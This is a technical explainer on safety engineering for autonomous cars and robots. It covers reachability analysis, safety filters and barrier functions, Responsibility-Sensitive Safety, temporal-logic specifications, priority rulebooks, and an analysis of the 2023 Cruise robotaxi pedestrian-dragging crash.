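A short formula describes the recoverable set for a car braking in a straight line. Most machines have no such formula, and engineers have to compute the set. The standard method is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which gives each state $s$ a value $V(s)$ by the rule

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

$\ell(s)$ is the margin in state $s$, negative when the state is a failure, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows if the system takes action $a$. The value $V(s)$ is the smaller of the current margin and the best value the system can reach next. Because $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, the computer starts with $V = \ell$ for every state and applies the rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each round extends the calculation one step further ahead.

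A car is travelling at 9 metres per second (32 km/h), and its half-second delay is already over. The margin is the distance to a person standing in the road. In each half-second step, the car can either hold its speed or brake, which slows it by 3 metres per second. It covers 3.75 metres while braking from 9 to 6 metres per second, 2.25 metres from 6 to 3, and 0.75 metres from 3 to a stop.

Suppose the person is 6 metres ahead. Before the first round, the value is 6. In the first round, braking leaves 2.25 metres and holding speed leaves 1.5, so the better action gives a value of 2.25. The second round adds another step, in which the car brakes from 6 to 3 metres per second and uses up the remaining 2.25 metres, so the value falls to 0. In the third round, the car needs another 0.75 metres to stop, and the value drops to −0.75. The car is then standing still, so the value no longer changes.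 The table also shows the values for a person 7 metres ahead.

| Steps looked ahead | Value, person 7 m ahead | Value, person 6 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 or more | 0.25 | −0.75 |

From 7 metres away, the car stops 25 centimetres short of the person, but from 6 metres it cannot stop in time. A controller that checked only two steps ahead would classify both states as safe. The final value is the smallest margin on the best available run. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes failure as avoidable where this value is zero or more and unavoidable where it is negative, given the dynamics, limits and disturbances the engineer has specified.

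The number of states makes this computation difficult. If the computer stores 100 values of each quantity, two quantities make 10,000 states and six make a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. A car with one pedestrian can already reach that limit, since each has a position on the road and the car also has a speed and a heading. Neural networks can approximate the values for larger problems. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) trained one in about two hours on a single graphics card for a simulated rocket with six variables. Because the network only estimates the values, the researchers also had to compute a bound on its error, which holds only with high confidence.

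### Filters that step in

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected an imminent crash, rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

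That system is a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would lead out of the recoverable set. The proposals can come from a person, a conventional program or a neural network that nobody fully understands. Hsu and colleagues show that, in principle, a perfect filter lets engineers design the controller for its task alone, because the filter blocks only the actions that would make failure unavoidable.

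The simplest filter leaves the controller in charge until one more step would make a collision unavoidable, then switches to full braking. Suppose the person is 16.75 metres ahead of the car, which is travelling at 9 metres per second. Full braking takes 6.75 metres, so the car has 10 metres to spare. If the controller holds the speed constant, the spare distance falls to 5.5 metres after one step and 1 metre after two, and the filter allows both. A third step would leave the car 3.5 metres too little room to stop, so the filter brakes at full force and the car stops 1 metre from the person. This is safe but unpleasant for the passengers. Borquez and colleagues note that such sudden switching also makes a machine's motion jittery when its controller keeps driving it towards the boundary.

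A *control barrier function* allows a gentler response. It is a function $b(s)$ that is zero or more inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it, and the filter limits how fast it may fall:

$$b\big(f(s,a)\big) \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,b(s), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposed action. If $b$ is the car's spare distance and $\gamma$ is 0.2, the car may use up at most a fifth of its spare distance in each step. Holding its speed would use 4.5 of its 10 spare metres, so to keep 8 metres it has to brake at about 3.1 metres per second squared, which is half its full braking force. With $\gamma = 1$, the filter would start braking as late as the switch does. The designer can therefore make the car react earlier by choosing a smaller $\gamma$, but the car will then also slow down for people it would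 never have hit.

In this example the barrier function came directly from the stopping distance. For a more complicated machine an engineer has to find one, and a plausible guess can fail. For example, a rule might require the car to stay at least one second's travel away from anybody. At 9 metres per second that means 9 metres, more than the 6.75 the car needs to stop. But after half a second of full braking the car is doing 6 metres per second with 5.25 metres left, which breaks the rule. A filter that enforced the rule would find no permitted action, even though the car could stop with 2 metres to spare. Zheng and colleagues warn that an invalid barrier function can leave a filter with no solution in this kind of emergency, such as when another driver cuts in. A rule of one and a half seconds works at speeds up to 9 metres per second, but at that speed it requires 13.5 metres, twice what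 the car needs.

Before a *predictive filter* passes on an action, it checks that the car could still carry out a fallback plan afterwards, such as braking to a stop before reaching the person. This means that nobody has to describe a large safe set in advance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the drawbacks of the three methods.

| Method | Work in advance | Work at each step | Cost in caution |
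|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Compute a value for every state, which grows exponentially with the number of variables | Look up a value | Little, if the modelled disturbances are realistic |
| Barrier function | Find a valid function, for which there is no general recipe | Solve a small optimisation problem | The filter rules out some recoverable states |
| Predictive filter | Specify a small safe set, such as standing still | Plan several steps ahead | Depends on the fallback plan and how far ahead it reaches |

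The methods overlap in practice. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that a controller taken directly from reachability never lets the value fall, so it is too cautious far from danger. Engineers therefore either switch it on only near the boundary or, in newer versions, let the value fall at a limited rate, as a barrier function does.

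A filter need not make a system worse at its task. Schoellig and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, with and without a barrier filter that kept the cart within part of its track. With the filter, the program stayed within the limit and learned the task in fewer attempts. This is a toy problem, but the same could happen elsewhere, because a learner that cannot leave the permitted region spends no time exploring outside it.

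Designers can also penalise failure during training instead of using a filter. Massiani and colleagues prove that, for systems without randomness and under mild conditions, a large enough finite penalty makes the best controller avoid failure from every state where failure is avoidable. They add that designers often cannot calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, and that a very large one can disrupt learning. The theorem applies only to the best controller, which training may not find.

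### When the person can walk into the car

So far the person has stood still. To allow for movement, engineers add a second player to the recursion:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}\,\min_{d} V\big(f(s,a,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

The car chooses $a$ to keep the value high, and the rule assumes that the surroundings produce the $d$ that makes it as low as possible. Hsu and colleagues trace this idea to Rufus Isaacs, who studied games of pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. The rule treats a pedestrian as somebody trying to get hit. Most pedestrians aren't, but this assumption covers everything they might do.

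If the person can walk at up to 2 metres per second and another vehicle behind prevents the car from reversing, no state is recoverable. Under full braking from 9 metres per second, the car stops in 1.5 seconds and 6.75 metres. The person can come 3 metres closer in that time, so a gap of 9.75 metres is enough for the car to stop before they meet. But the recursion continues after the car stops, and the person can keep walking until they bump into it. The value is therefore negative however far away the person starts.

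The calculation is correct, so the definition of failure has to change. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes the same point with a car boxed in by others on a highway. No action by the car can guarantee that the others won't hit it, and forbidding it from getting into that position would mean keeping it parked.

*Passive safety* counts a collision as a failure only if the robot is moving when it happens. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves this property for a broad class of controllers, with obstacles that may move in any way up to a known top speed. For the car at 30 km/h, the proof would require enough room to stop plus the distance the person can walk in the meantime. The car needs 10 metres and 1.9 seconds to stop, and a person moving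 at 2 metres per second covers 3.8 metres in that time, so the total is about 14 metres. The paper also proves that its robots can reach a destination and cross intersections, so they do not achieve safety simply by never moving.

But a robot can satisfy this definition even if it stops right in front of somebody. Suppose the car pulls out and stops 4 metres in front of a cyclist who is riding at 5 metres per second, takes a second to react, and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The cyclist needs 9.2 metres to stop and crashes into the car, which still counts as passively safe because it was stationary. Under the stricter *passive friendly safety*, which Mitsch and colleagues also proved, the robot must leave others enough room to avoid the collision. To apply it, an engineer also has to know how slowly other people might react and how weakly they might brake.

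### Asking only that the car not cause the crash

The law already requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and courts decide case by case what is reasonable. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye, turns one interpretation of this duty into formulas. It rests on five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. A car that follows these rules should not cause a crash, though it may still be involved in one.

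The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case the front car suddenly brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for. The rear car does not respond for a time $\rho$, during which it may even be accelerating at $a$, and then it brakes at $b_r$ or harder. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of at least

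$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which the rear car can also use.

In this example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4. If the front car may brake at up to 8, the required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If it may brake at no more than 6, its braking distance grows from 25 to 33 metres and the required gap shrinks to 32 metres. If the rear car had to allow for unlimited braking, it would have to stay 65 metres back, as if the front car were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues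 acknowledge that this distance would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set these numbers, because the numbers determine what each driver may assume about the others.

The proof that this works is by induction. A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the minimum. Once the gap becomes too small, the rear car has $\rho$ seconds to respond and must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is big enough again or the car has stopped. Because the gap was sufficient just before it became too small, this response is always in time. The car can therefore go from one safe situation to the next indefinitely, which makes the set of states it passes through invariant. It can also treat each neighbouring vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this separate treatment could easily fail under different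 rules. If a front car also had to speed up when another vehicle approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) presents RSS more as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than as a guide to how to drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that a car may accelerate and brake freely within its limits while the gap is large enough. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), the situation of two cars side by side counts as dangerous only when the distance along the road and the sideways distance are both too small.

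The minimum distance is cautious even when its assumptions are right. Suppose the rear car holds its speed while it reacts and then brakes at 6 instead of 4 metres per second squared. Behind a car that brakes at 8, it needs only 18 metres. Between 18 and 40 metres, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous although this car could avoid a crash. *ScenePilot* (2026), which describes a system for generating difficult test scenes, says this caution is desirable in deployed cars but a drawback in testing, because it excludes many near-crashes that a car could physically avoid. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) says that explicit rules like RSS make their assumptions easy to inspect, but that their suitability depends on the shape of the encounter, the model of motion and the chosen parameters.

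The three ways of defining failure give different verdicts on the same crashes.

| What happens | Any collision is a failure | Colliding while moving is a failure | Causing a collision is a failure (RSS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist rides into the back of the car while it waits at a red light | Failure | Safe | Safe |
| The car cuts in front of a cyclist and stops, and the cyclist hits it | Failure | Safe | Failure |
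| The car keeps the RSS distance, the car in front brakes harder than RSS assumes, and they collide | Failure | Failure | Safe |

RSS gives the most sensible result for the two cyclists. The last row is harder to accept, because the rear car is blameless only if the assumed braking was reasonable. If the rear car keeps a 32-metre gap based on the front car braking at no more than 6 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 29 km/h in the worst case, where the rear car accelerates before it responds and then brakes no harder than it must. Passengers in the front car would be hurt just as badly whether or not anyone had broken a rule.

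Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extend the idea of responsibility to a whole journey. Each vehicle is responsible for the free space that the traffic rules assign to it. The whole trip is safe if the vehicle drives safely when following a road, merging and crossing, and if the transitions between these situations meet some simple conditions. Bozga and Sifakis assume that others obey the traffic rules and that a separate module has already solved perception. The only obstacles in their model are vehicles and signals, so it does not cover a child who runs out between parked vans.

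### What a proof covers

A proof of invariance covers every run that the model allows, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested, which makes it much stronger than any number of safe test drives. But the proof applies only to the model, and Mitsch and colleagues state that formal verification cannot show whether the model is realistic. A guarantee rules out only a specified class of failures under specified conditions, and Hsu and colleagues reject the objection that engineers who offer one are promising absolute safety.

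One of those conditions is the machine's own behaviour. Suppose a filter lets the car come within 10 metres of a person at 30 km/h because its designers assumed braking of 6 metres per second squared. If the road is slippery and the car brakes at only 3, it hits the person at about 21 km/h. If the designers had assumed 3, the car would have to slow to 23 km/h at the same distance, even on dry days. Zheng and colleagues give ice as an example of a danger that can make both a controller and its filter fail if neither models it.

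The proof also assumes that the car has an accurate measurement of the current state. If the car detects a person 0.3 seconds late at 30 km/h, it travels another 2.5 metres before it brakes, which can make a collision unavoidable. Engineers can account for measurement errors in the proof if they know the maximum size, as Mitsch and colleagues did for position and speed. But if the sensors miss a person completely, a safety margin can't help, because there is no measured position to add it to.

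Finally, the proof takes the failure set as given. The driverless car in Austin that stopped and obstructed an emergency medical crew had hit nobody, so it was safe under all three definitions in the table. A filter that prevented every collision would not have prevented the obstruction, and might have caused the car to stop.

### How a wrong assumption shows itself

On the slippery road, the filter's calculations look normal until the car brakes and fails to slow down as predicted. Many filters can relax their condition slightly, at a penalty, when they cannot meet it, and counting how often this happens can give engineers an earlier warning.

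*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The researchers trained a barrier function on data with a friction coefficient of 1.0, then lowered the friction to 0.85 and 0.70 without changing any of the models. They tested the system at 4 metres per second on 16 new obstacle layouts. At 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 layouts and reached its goal on 10, while with the filter the system was unsafe on none and reached its goal on 13. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 and reached its goal on 6, compared with 1 and 11 with the filter. The filter relaxed its condition in 0.16% of steps at the original friction, 1.4% at 0.85 and 1.0% at 0.70.

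Sixteen layouts are not many, and even the difference between 7 and 1 fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, the filter was useful even though one of its assumptions was wrong and its guarantee no longer held. An operator could record how often a filter relaxes its condition, as an early warning that the road or the vehicle no longer matches the model. The rate would not show how large the error is, since it was lower at the friction value further from the true one.

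### How reviewers judged these methods in 2026

Schoellig and colleagues see a different advantage in each method and do not name a best one. In their view, reachability most closely approximates the recoverable set, barrier functions are easier to obtain, and predictive filters avoid computing a large set in advance. They also accept that strict constraints can be impossible to meet or far too cautious when a system's behaviour is uncertain, so many designers let filters relax the constraints or limit only the probability of failure. One of the open problems they list is how a system can keep learning in use without losing its guarantees, since a proof about an earlier version of the controller may not apply to the current one.

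Zheng and colleagues are more critical, arguing that the strongest guarantees depend on idealised assumptions, such as exactly known equations of motion, that may not hold on real roads. They also find that filters that assume the worst of every other road user tend to leave the car unable to proceed. They think a quick switch to a fallback suits faults inside the vehicle, such as a failed sensor, but they favour plans that branch for dealing with other people's behaviour. For example, a car approaching a parked van can choose a speed that lets it carry on if nobody appears and stop if somebody does, and put off the decision until it can see. If a filter reacts only after a child has appeared, the car may already be in a doomed state.

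One proposal combines the two approaches by requiring each branch of the plan to end in a control-invariant set, so that a filter can take over from there. This seems the most practical of the proposals, although it only works for events that someone has included as a branch.

Zheng and colleagues describe a larger problem, which they call the "Verification Gap". Engineers can prove that a vehicle will respect physical limits if the errors in its state estimates are bounded, but they have no comparable way to prove that it has understood an unfamiliar scene correctly. Researchers have begun to build filters for common-sense dangers, including some that use features a neural network has learned. A household robot would need such a filter to avoid leaving a blanket on a space heater, because the recursion can't start until someone supplies a margin $\ell$ that is negative when a blanket lies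 on something hot.

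## Writing rules about sequences of events and ranking rules that conflict

The search for recoverable states starts from a failure set, but some rules of the road can't be written as a set of states. For example, a driver who has stopped for a person at a crossing must wait until the crossing is clear. As with the car that passed the stopped school bus, you can't tell from a photograph whether the driver kept this rule, because it depends on the order of events.

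### "Nothing bad happens" and "something good eventually happens"

Computer scientists faced this problem when specifying programs that run indefinitely. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), Leslie Lamport divided the requirements into two kinds. A *safety* property states that nothing bad ever happens, such as "the car does not leave while anyone is on the crossing." A *liveness* property states that something good eventually happens, such as "the car eventually leaves."

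Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a property $P$ as a set of infinite runs, namely the acceptable ones. $P$ is a safety property if every unacceptable run $\sigma$ goes wrong at some definite step $i$, after which no continuation $\tau$ can put it right:

$$\sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{0..i}\,\tau \notin P.$$

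A car that leaves the crossing too early has broken the rule for good, whatever it does next. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has some acceptable continuation:

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \tau:\ \alpha\,\tau \in P.$$

A rule that the car must eventually drive on is a liveness property. No recording of a waiting car can prove a breach of it, because the car could still set off in the next second. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "Wait until the crossing is clear, then drive on", the safety property is that the car doesn't drive on before the crossing is clear, and the liveness property is that it eventually does.

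The distinction explains why a parked car can count as safe. The car obeys every rule that only forbids something, and adding more prohibitions cannot change that, so the specification must also require something, such as reaching the destination.

But "eventually" is too weak for a passenger who wants to arrive by a certain time. Adding a deadline, such as "reach the destination within 40 minutes", turns the requirement into a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because nothing that happens after the 40 minutes can undo a violation. The parked car violates this requirement. A late arrival need not endanger anybody, so the formal meaning of "safety" is wider than the everyday one. Control engineers often call such requirements "liveness" instead. For example, Borquez and colleagues use that term for the requirement that their simulated rocket reach its landing pad within one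 second.

### Scoring a run against a timed rule

Engineers can write rules with deadlines in *signal temporal logic*, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004 for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed. It adds two operators to ordinary comparisons: $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally") means that something holds at every moment, and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}$ means that it holds at some moment within the next 2 seconds. Suppose that whenever the car is less than 10 metres from an occupied crossing, it must slow to 1 metre per second or less within 2 seconds. With $d$ for the distance and $v$ for the speed, the rule is

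$$\mathbf{G}\big(d < 10 \ \Rightarrow\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\ v \le 1\big).$$

A run either satisfies this or does not, but engineers usually also want to know by how much. The *robustness score* extends the idea of the smallest margin over a run. "At every moment" takes the smallest margin, as before, and "at some moment" takes the largest. A car can satisfy an "if … then" rule either by making the condition false or by doing what it requires, so the score takes the larger of those two margins:

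$$\rho = \min_{t}\ \max\Big\{d(t) - 10,\ \max_{t' \in [t,\,t+2]} \big(1 - v(t')\big)\Big\}.$$

In this run, the car approaches at 8 metres per second, slows by 2 metres per second every second, and stops 4 metres short of the crossing.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance − 10 | Best of 1 − speed in the next 2 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 10 | −3 | 10 |
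| 1 | 13 | 6 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | −6 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest number in the last column is 1, so the run passes. If the car had eased off its brakes after two seconds and then slowed by only 1 metre per second each second, it would still have been moving at 2 metres per second at the end of the window that opened at second 2. The score would then have been −1.

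The car passes by a smaller margin than the table shows, because the table includes only one sample per second. The score over continuous time is 0.07. At 1.54 seconds the car is barely outside 10 metres, and two seconds later it is moving at 0.93 metres per second. A monitor that samples too rarely can therefore overstate the margin or miss a breach.

The score also compares metres with metres per second. Somebody has to decide how many metres count as much as 1 metre per second, and a different choice can change which of two runs scores higher. The choice cannot turn a pass into a fail, because changing the units never changes the sign of a margin.

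### Making the past part of the state

The rule about waiting at the crossing needs only one extra piece of information, whether the car has stopped for somebody who is still crossing. Let $m$ be 1 from when the car stops for a person until the crossing is clear, and 0 otherwise. If the state includes $m$, the rule no longer concerns a sequence of events. The failure set is every state in which $m = 1$ and the car is moving, so a photograph that also showed $m$ would reveal a breach. Engineers can then compute recoverable states and build filters as before.

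Zheng and colleagues write safety specifications in a similar form. They track a *mode*, such as "view clear" or "view blocked", alongside the car's physical state, and require the physical state always to be in the safe set for the current mode. The extra variable can also describe the future. Bozga and Sifakis include both a traffic light's colour and the time until it turns red in its state. At 8 metres per second, a car needs 2.5 seconds to get through a 20-metre junction, so the rule "do not enter unless you can get out before red" can be checked from the present state by comparing 2.5 seconds with the time left until red.

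In principle, adding variables to the state works for every safety property in the formal sense, since the state could include the whole history of the run. But each added variable makes the calculation longer. On a grid with 100 values for each quantity, a yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, and a running total multiplies it by 100.

Running totals are useful for small exposures that add up. The hazard analysis for the street required a car to clear the only free lane within 30 seconds of stopping. A car that stops for 25 seconds to let out a passenger meets this limit every time, but twelve such stops in an hour block the street for five minutes. The specification can therefore include a variable $z$ for the seconds of blocking in the current hour, and forbid $z$ from exceeding, say, 120. After four stops, $z$ is 100. A fifth would take it to 125, so the car has to look ahead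 and leave the passenger elsewhere, just as it has to brake while it still has room to stop.

A limit on a total must also apply to the right thing. If each car counts only its own stops, five cars can use 100 seconds each and block the street for more than eight minutes in the hour without any of them exceeding its limit. Counting by street instead of by car prevents this, provided the cars can share the total. The same problem arises with a robot arm. Its speed limits apply to each bump separately, so an installer worried about someone being bumped all day would have to add a counter.

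### Averages and comparisons between runs

A memory variable records events in one run, but some requirements depend on several runs. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called these requirements *hyperproperties* in a 2010 paper of that name. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, so an inspector can judge each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, where a system is defined as the set of all runs it can produce.

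The simplest case is a limit on an average, which cannot be expressed as a list of permitted trips. Suppose a city requires that robotaxis block the lane for no more than 20 seconds per trip on average, and that each of two operators can produce only two kinds of trip, in equal numbers. The first operator's trips block the lane for 25 and 5 seconds, an average of 15, so it complies. Both kinds of trip by the second operator block the lane for 25 seconds, so it does not comply. If the list includes the 25-second trip, the second operator wrongly passes, and if the list omits it, the first wrongly fails. Adding a memory variable inside a single trip cannot help, because the 25-second trip is the same for both operators.

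Rules that compare two cases raise the same difficulty. Suppose the car must give a person in dark clothes as much room as a person in bright clothes. If it passes somebody in a dark coat at 1.2 metres, an inspector cannot tell whether it complied without knowing how much room it would have given the same person in a bright coat. In a simulator, engineers can run two copies of the same street with only the coat changed, treat the pair as one larger state, and forbid the two distances from differing by more than 10 centimetres. A car in service has only one run, so nobody can check the rule from its log alone.

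Running copies of the system side by side does not work for an average over every trip a fleet might make, because no fixed number of copies is enough. An operator can still treat the fleet's whole history as one long run and keep a running total of what has happened, so that "no more than three injuries this year" becomes a limit on the state. But a claim that the fleet injures somebody less than once in ten million kilometres also covers trips it has not made yet, which a running total cannot include.

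### When the car cannot keep every rule

Memory variables let an engineer add many more rules, so two rules are more likely to conflict. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire truck crossing on red with its siren on. The collision injured a passenger. The green light allowed the robotaxi to go, but the duty to yield to emergency vehicles took priority.

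On the street with the parked vans, an ambulance comes up behind the car, and the nearest gap where the car can pull in is 60 metres ahead. The car would take 7.2 seconds to get there at the speed limit of 30 km/h, and 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h. The car cannot both obey the limit and clear the way as fast as possible.

One way to settle such conflicts is a *rulebook*, a method that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed for the driverless cars of the company nuTonomy. They define a rule as a function that gives each run a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance and a higher score means a worse violation. A run here includes the movements of everyone else on the road as well as the car's own. The rulebook then puts the rules in order of priority. Run $x$ is at least as good as run $y$ if,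 for every rule on which $x$ does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which $x$ does better:

$$\text{whenever } r(y) < r(x), \text{ some } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

A rulebook only ranks the available runs, however bad they all are, so it never rules out every action, as a safety filter can. Censi and colleagues therefore pay most attention to how a rule should score a run that breaks it. A speed rule that scores every violation as 1 gives no reason to slow down once the car is over the limit, so they suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies, so that braking still improves the score when the car is in a doomed state.

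When one rule ranks above another, any improvement on the higher rule outweighs any loss on the lower one. Ranking the ambulance rule above the speed limit would therefore justify driving past the vans at 80 km/h to save the ambulance a tenth of a second. The engineer can prevent this by giving delays of less than 10 seconds a score of zero. The car then satisfies the ambulance rule completely at 30 km/h, and the choice of speed depends on the speed limit. The engineer can also rank each limit by the loss it protects against. The 15 km/h limit beside the gaps between the vans protects children, so it belongs above the ambulance rule, even if an ordinary speed limit belongs below it.

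### A van, a cyclist and a solid line

Censi and colleagues work through a case in which an obstacle partly blocks the car's lane. Suppose the obstacle is a badly parked van, next to a solid line that the car should not cross. The car can choose among four runs, and most of the scores are 0 or 1 for simplicity.

| Run | Blocked by the van | Crosses the line | Passes or stops too close | Length of path |
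|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longer |
| C: cross the line slightly | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longer still |
| D: swing out wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule against getting blocked has the highest priority and the rule about path length has the lowest. The rules about the line and about closeness are in between, and the rulebook does not rank them against each other. B beats A because it does better on the top rule and is worse only on path length. C and D also beat A, and C beats D because it is shorter. The rulebook does not rank B against C, because B is worse on closeness, C is worse on the line, and the two do equally well on the top rule.

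*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes rules of equal rank from rules that have no ranking relative to each other. Censi and colleagues let engineers merge equally ranked rules into one score, for example in a weighted sum. They present the missing ranking as a useful freedom, because whoever writes a specification can settle what matters and leave the rest to the car's builder. If the builder ranks the line above closeness, the order from best to worst is B, C, D, A. If the builder ranks closeness above the line, it is C, D, B, A.

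Either order is acceptable for a van, but suppose the obstacle is a slow cyclist. The car can now follow at a proper distance, so run A scores 0 on closeness, although the cyclist still holds the car up. If an oncoming lorry rules out C and D, only A and B remain. The rulebook treats getting held up as the worst violation, so B, squeezing past the cyclist, ranks above A whichever way the builder ranked the line against closeness.

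The team can fix this by splitting the closeness rule into one for objects and one for people, and ranking the rule for people highest. The order for the cyclist then becomes C, D, A, B, so the car crosses the line when it can and otherwise waits. The team might never notice the mistake if it tested the rulebook only on parked vans.

Rankings can also reflect blame. In another example by Censi and colleagues, a car that cannot stop must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other lane. They rank avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding all others, so the car stays in its lane. They say this ranking fully captures Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Strict priority is hard to defend here, because the car would accept a blameless crash at 50 km/h to avoid one at 5 km/h that is its fault, although the first involves a hundred times as much energy.

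Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulators set the main priorities after a public debate and developers fill in the rest of the order. This division seems right, since whether a cyclist's space matters more than a painted line is not an engineering question. But the car needs a complete order to choose a run, so developers must decide anything the regulator leaves open.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

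The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, the earlier example of a missing hazard, belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators and an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. It filed both reports with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two reports.

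At about 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction towards a crossing on the far side, where a woman had started to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
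|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing. The robotaxi is doing about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking and carries her along. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
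| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with the woman underneath. |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in the wheels' rotation and begins to stop the car. |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for the last time, about 20 feet further on. |

Exponent and Koopman differ over the first collision. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian only if it had commanded the brakes by the moment she landed in its lane, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman examines the robotaxi's earlier behavior. It sped up the whole time she was crossing its lane because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived, and this may have broken a California rule on approaching pedestrians. It was also tracking her and the Nissan on converging paths two seconds before they met, but did not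 account for a possible collision between them. On both accounts, the robotaxi had almost no room left by the time she landed. Its behavior after stopping is a separate issue, because it then only had to stay where it was.

The software moved the car because it had wrongly recorded the collision as a side impact. It worked out the point of impact from the last tracked positions, but the car's body had largely hidden the woman from the relevant sensors. The programmed response to a frontal impact was an emergency stop, while the response to this kind of side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software treated the position as unacceptable and drove on.

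The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman beneath it. Her legs were visible to one of its side cameras throughout. It stopped after 20 feet only because her body interfered with a wheel, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the car requested guidance from remote staff but set off without waiting for it. The staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

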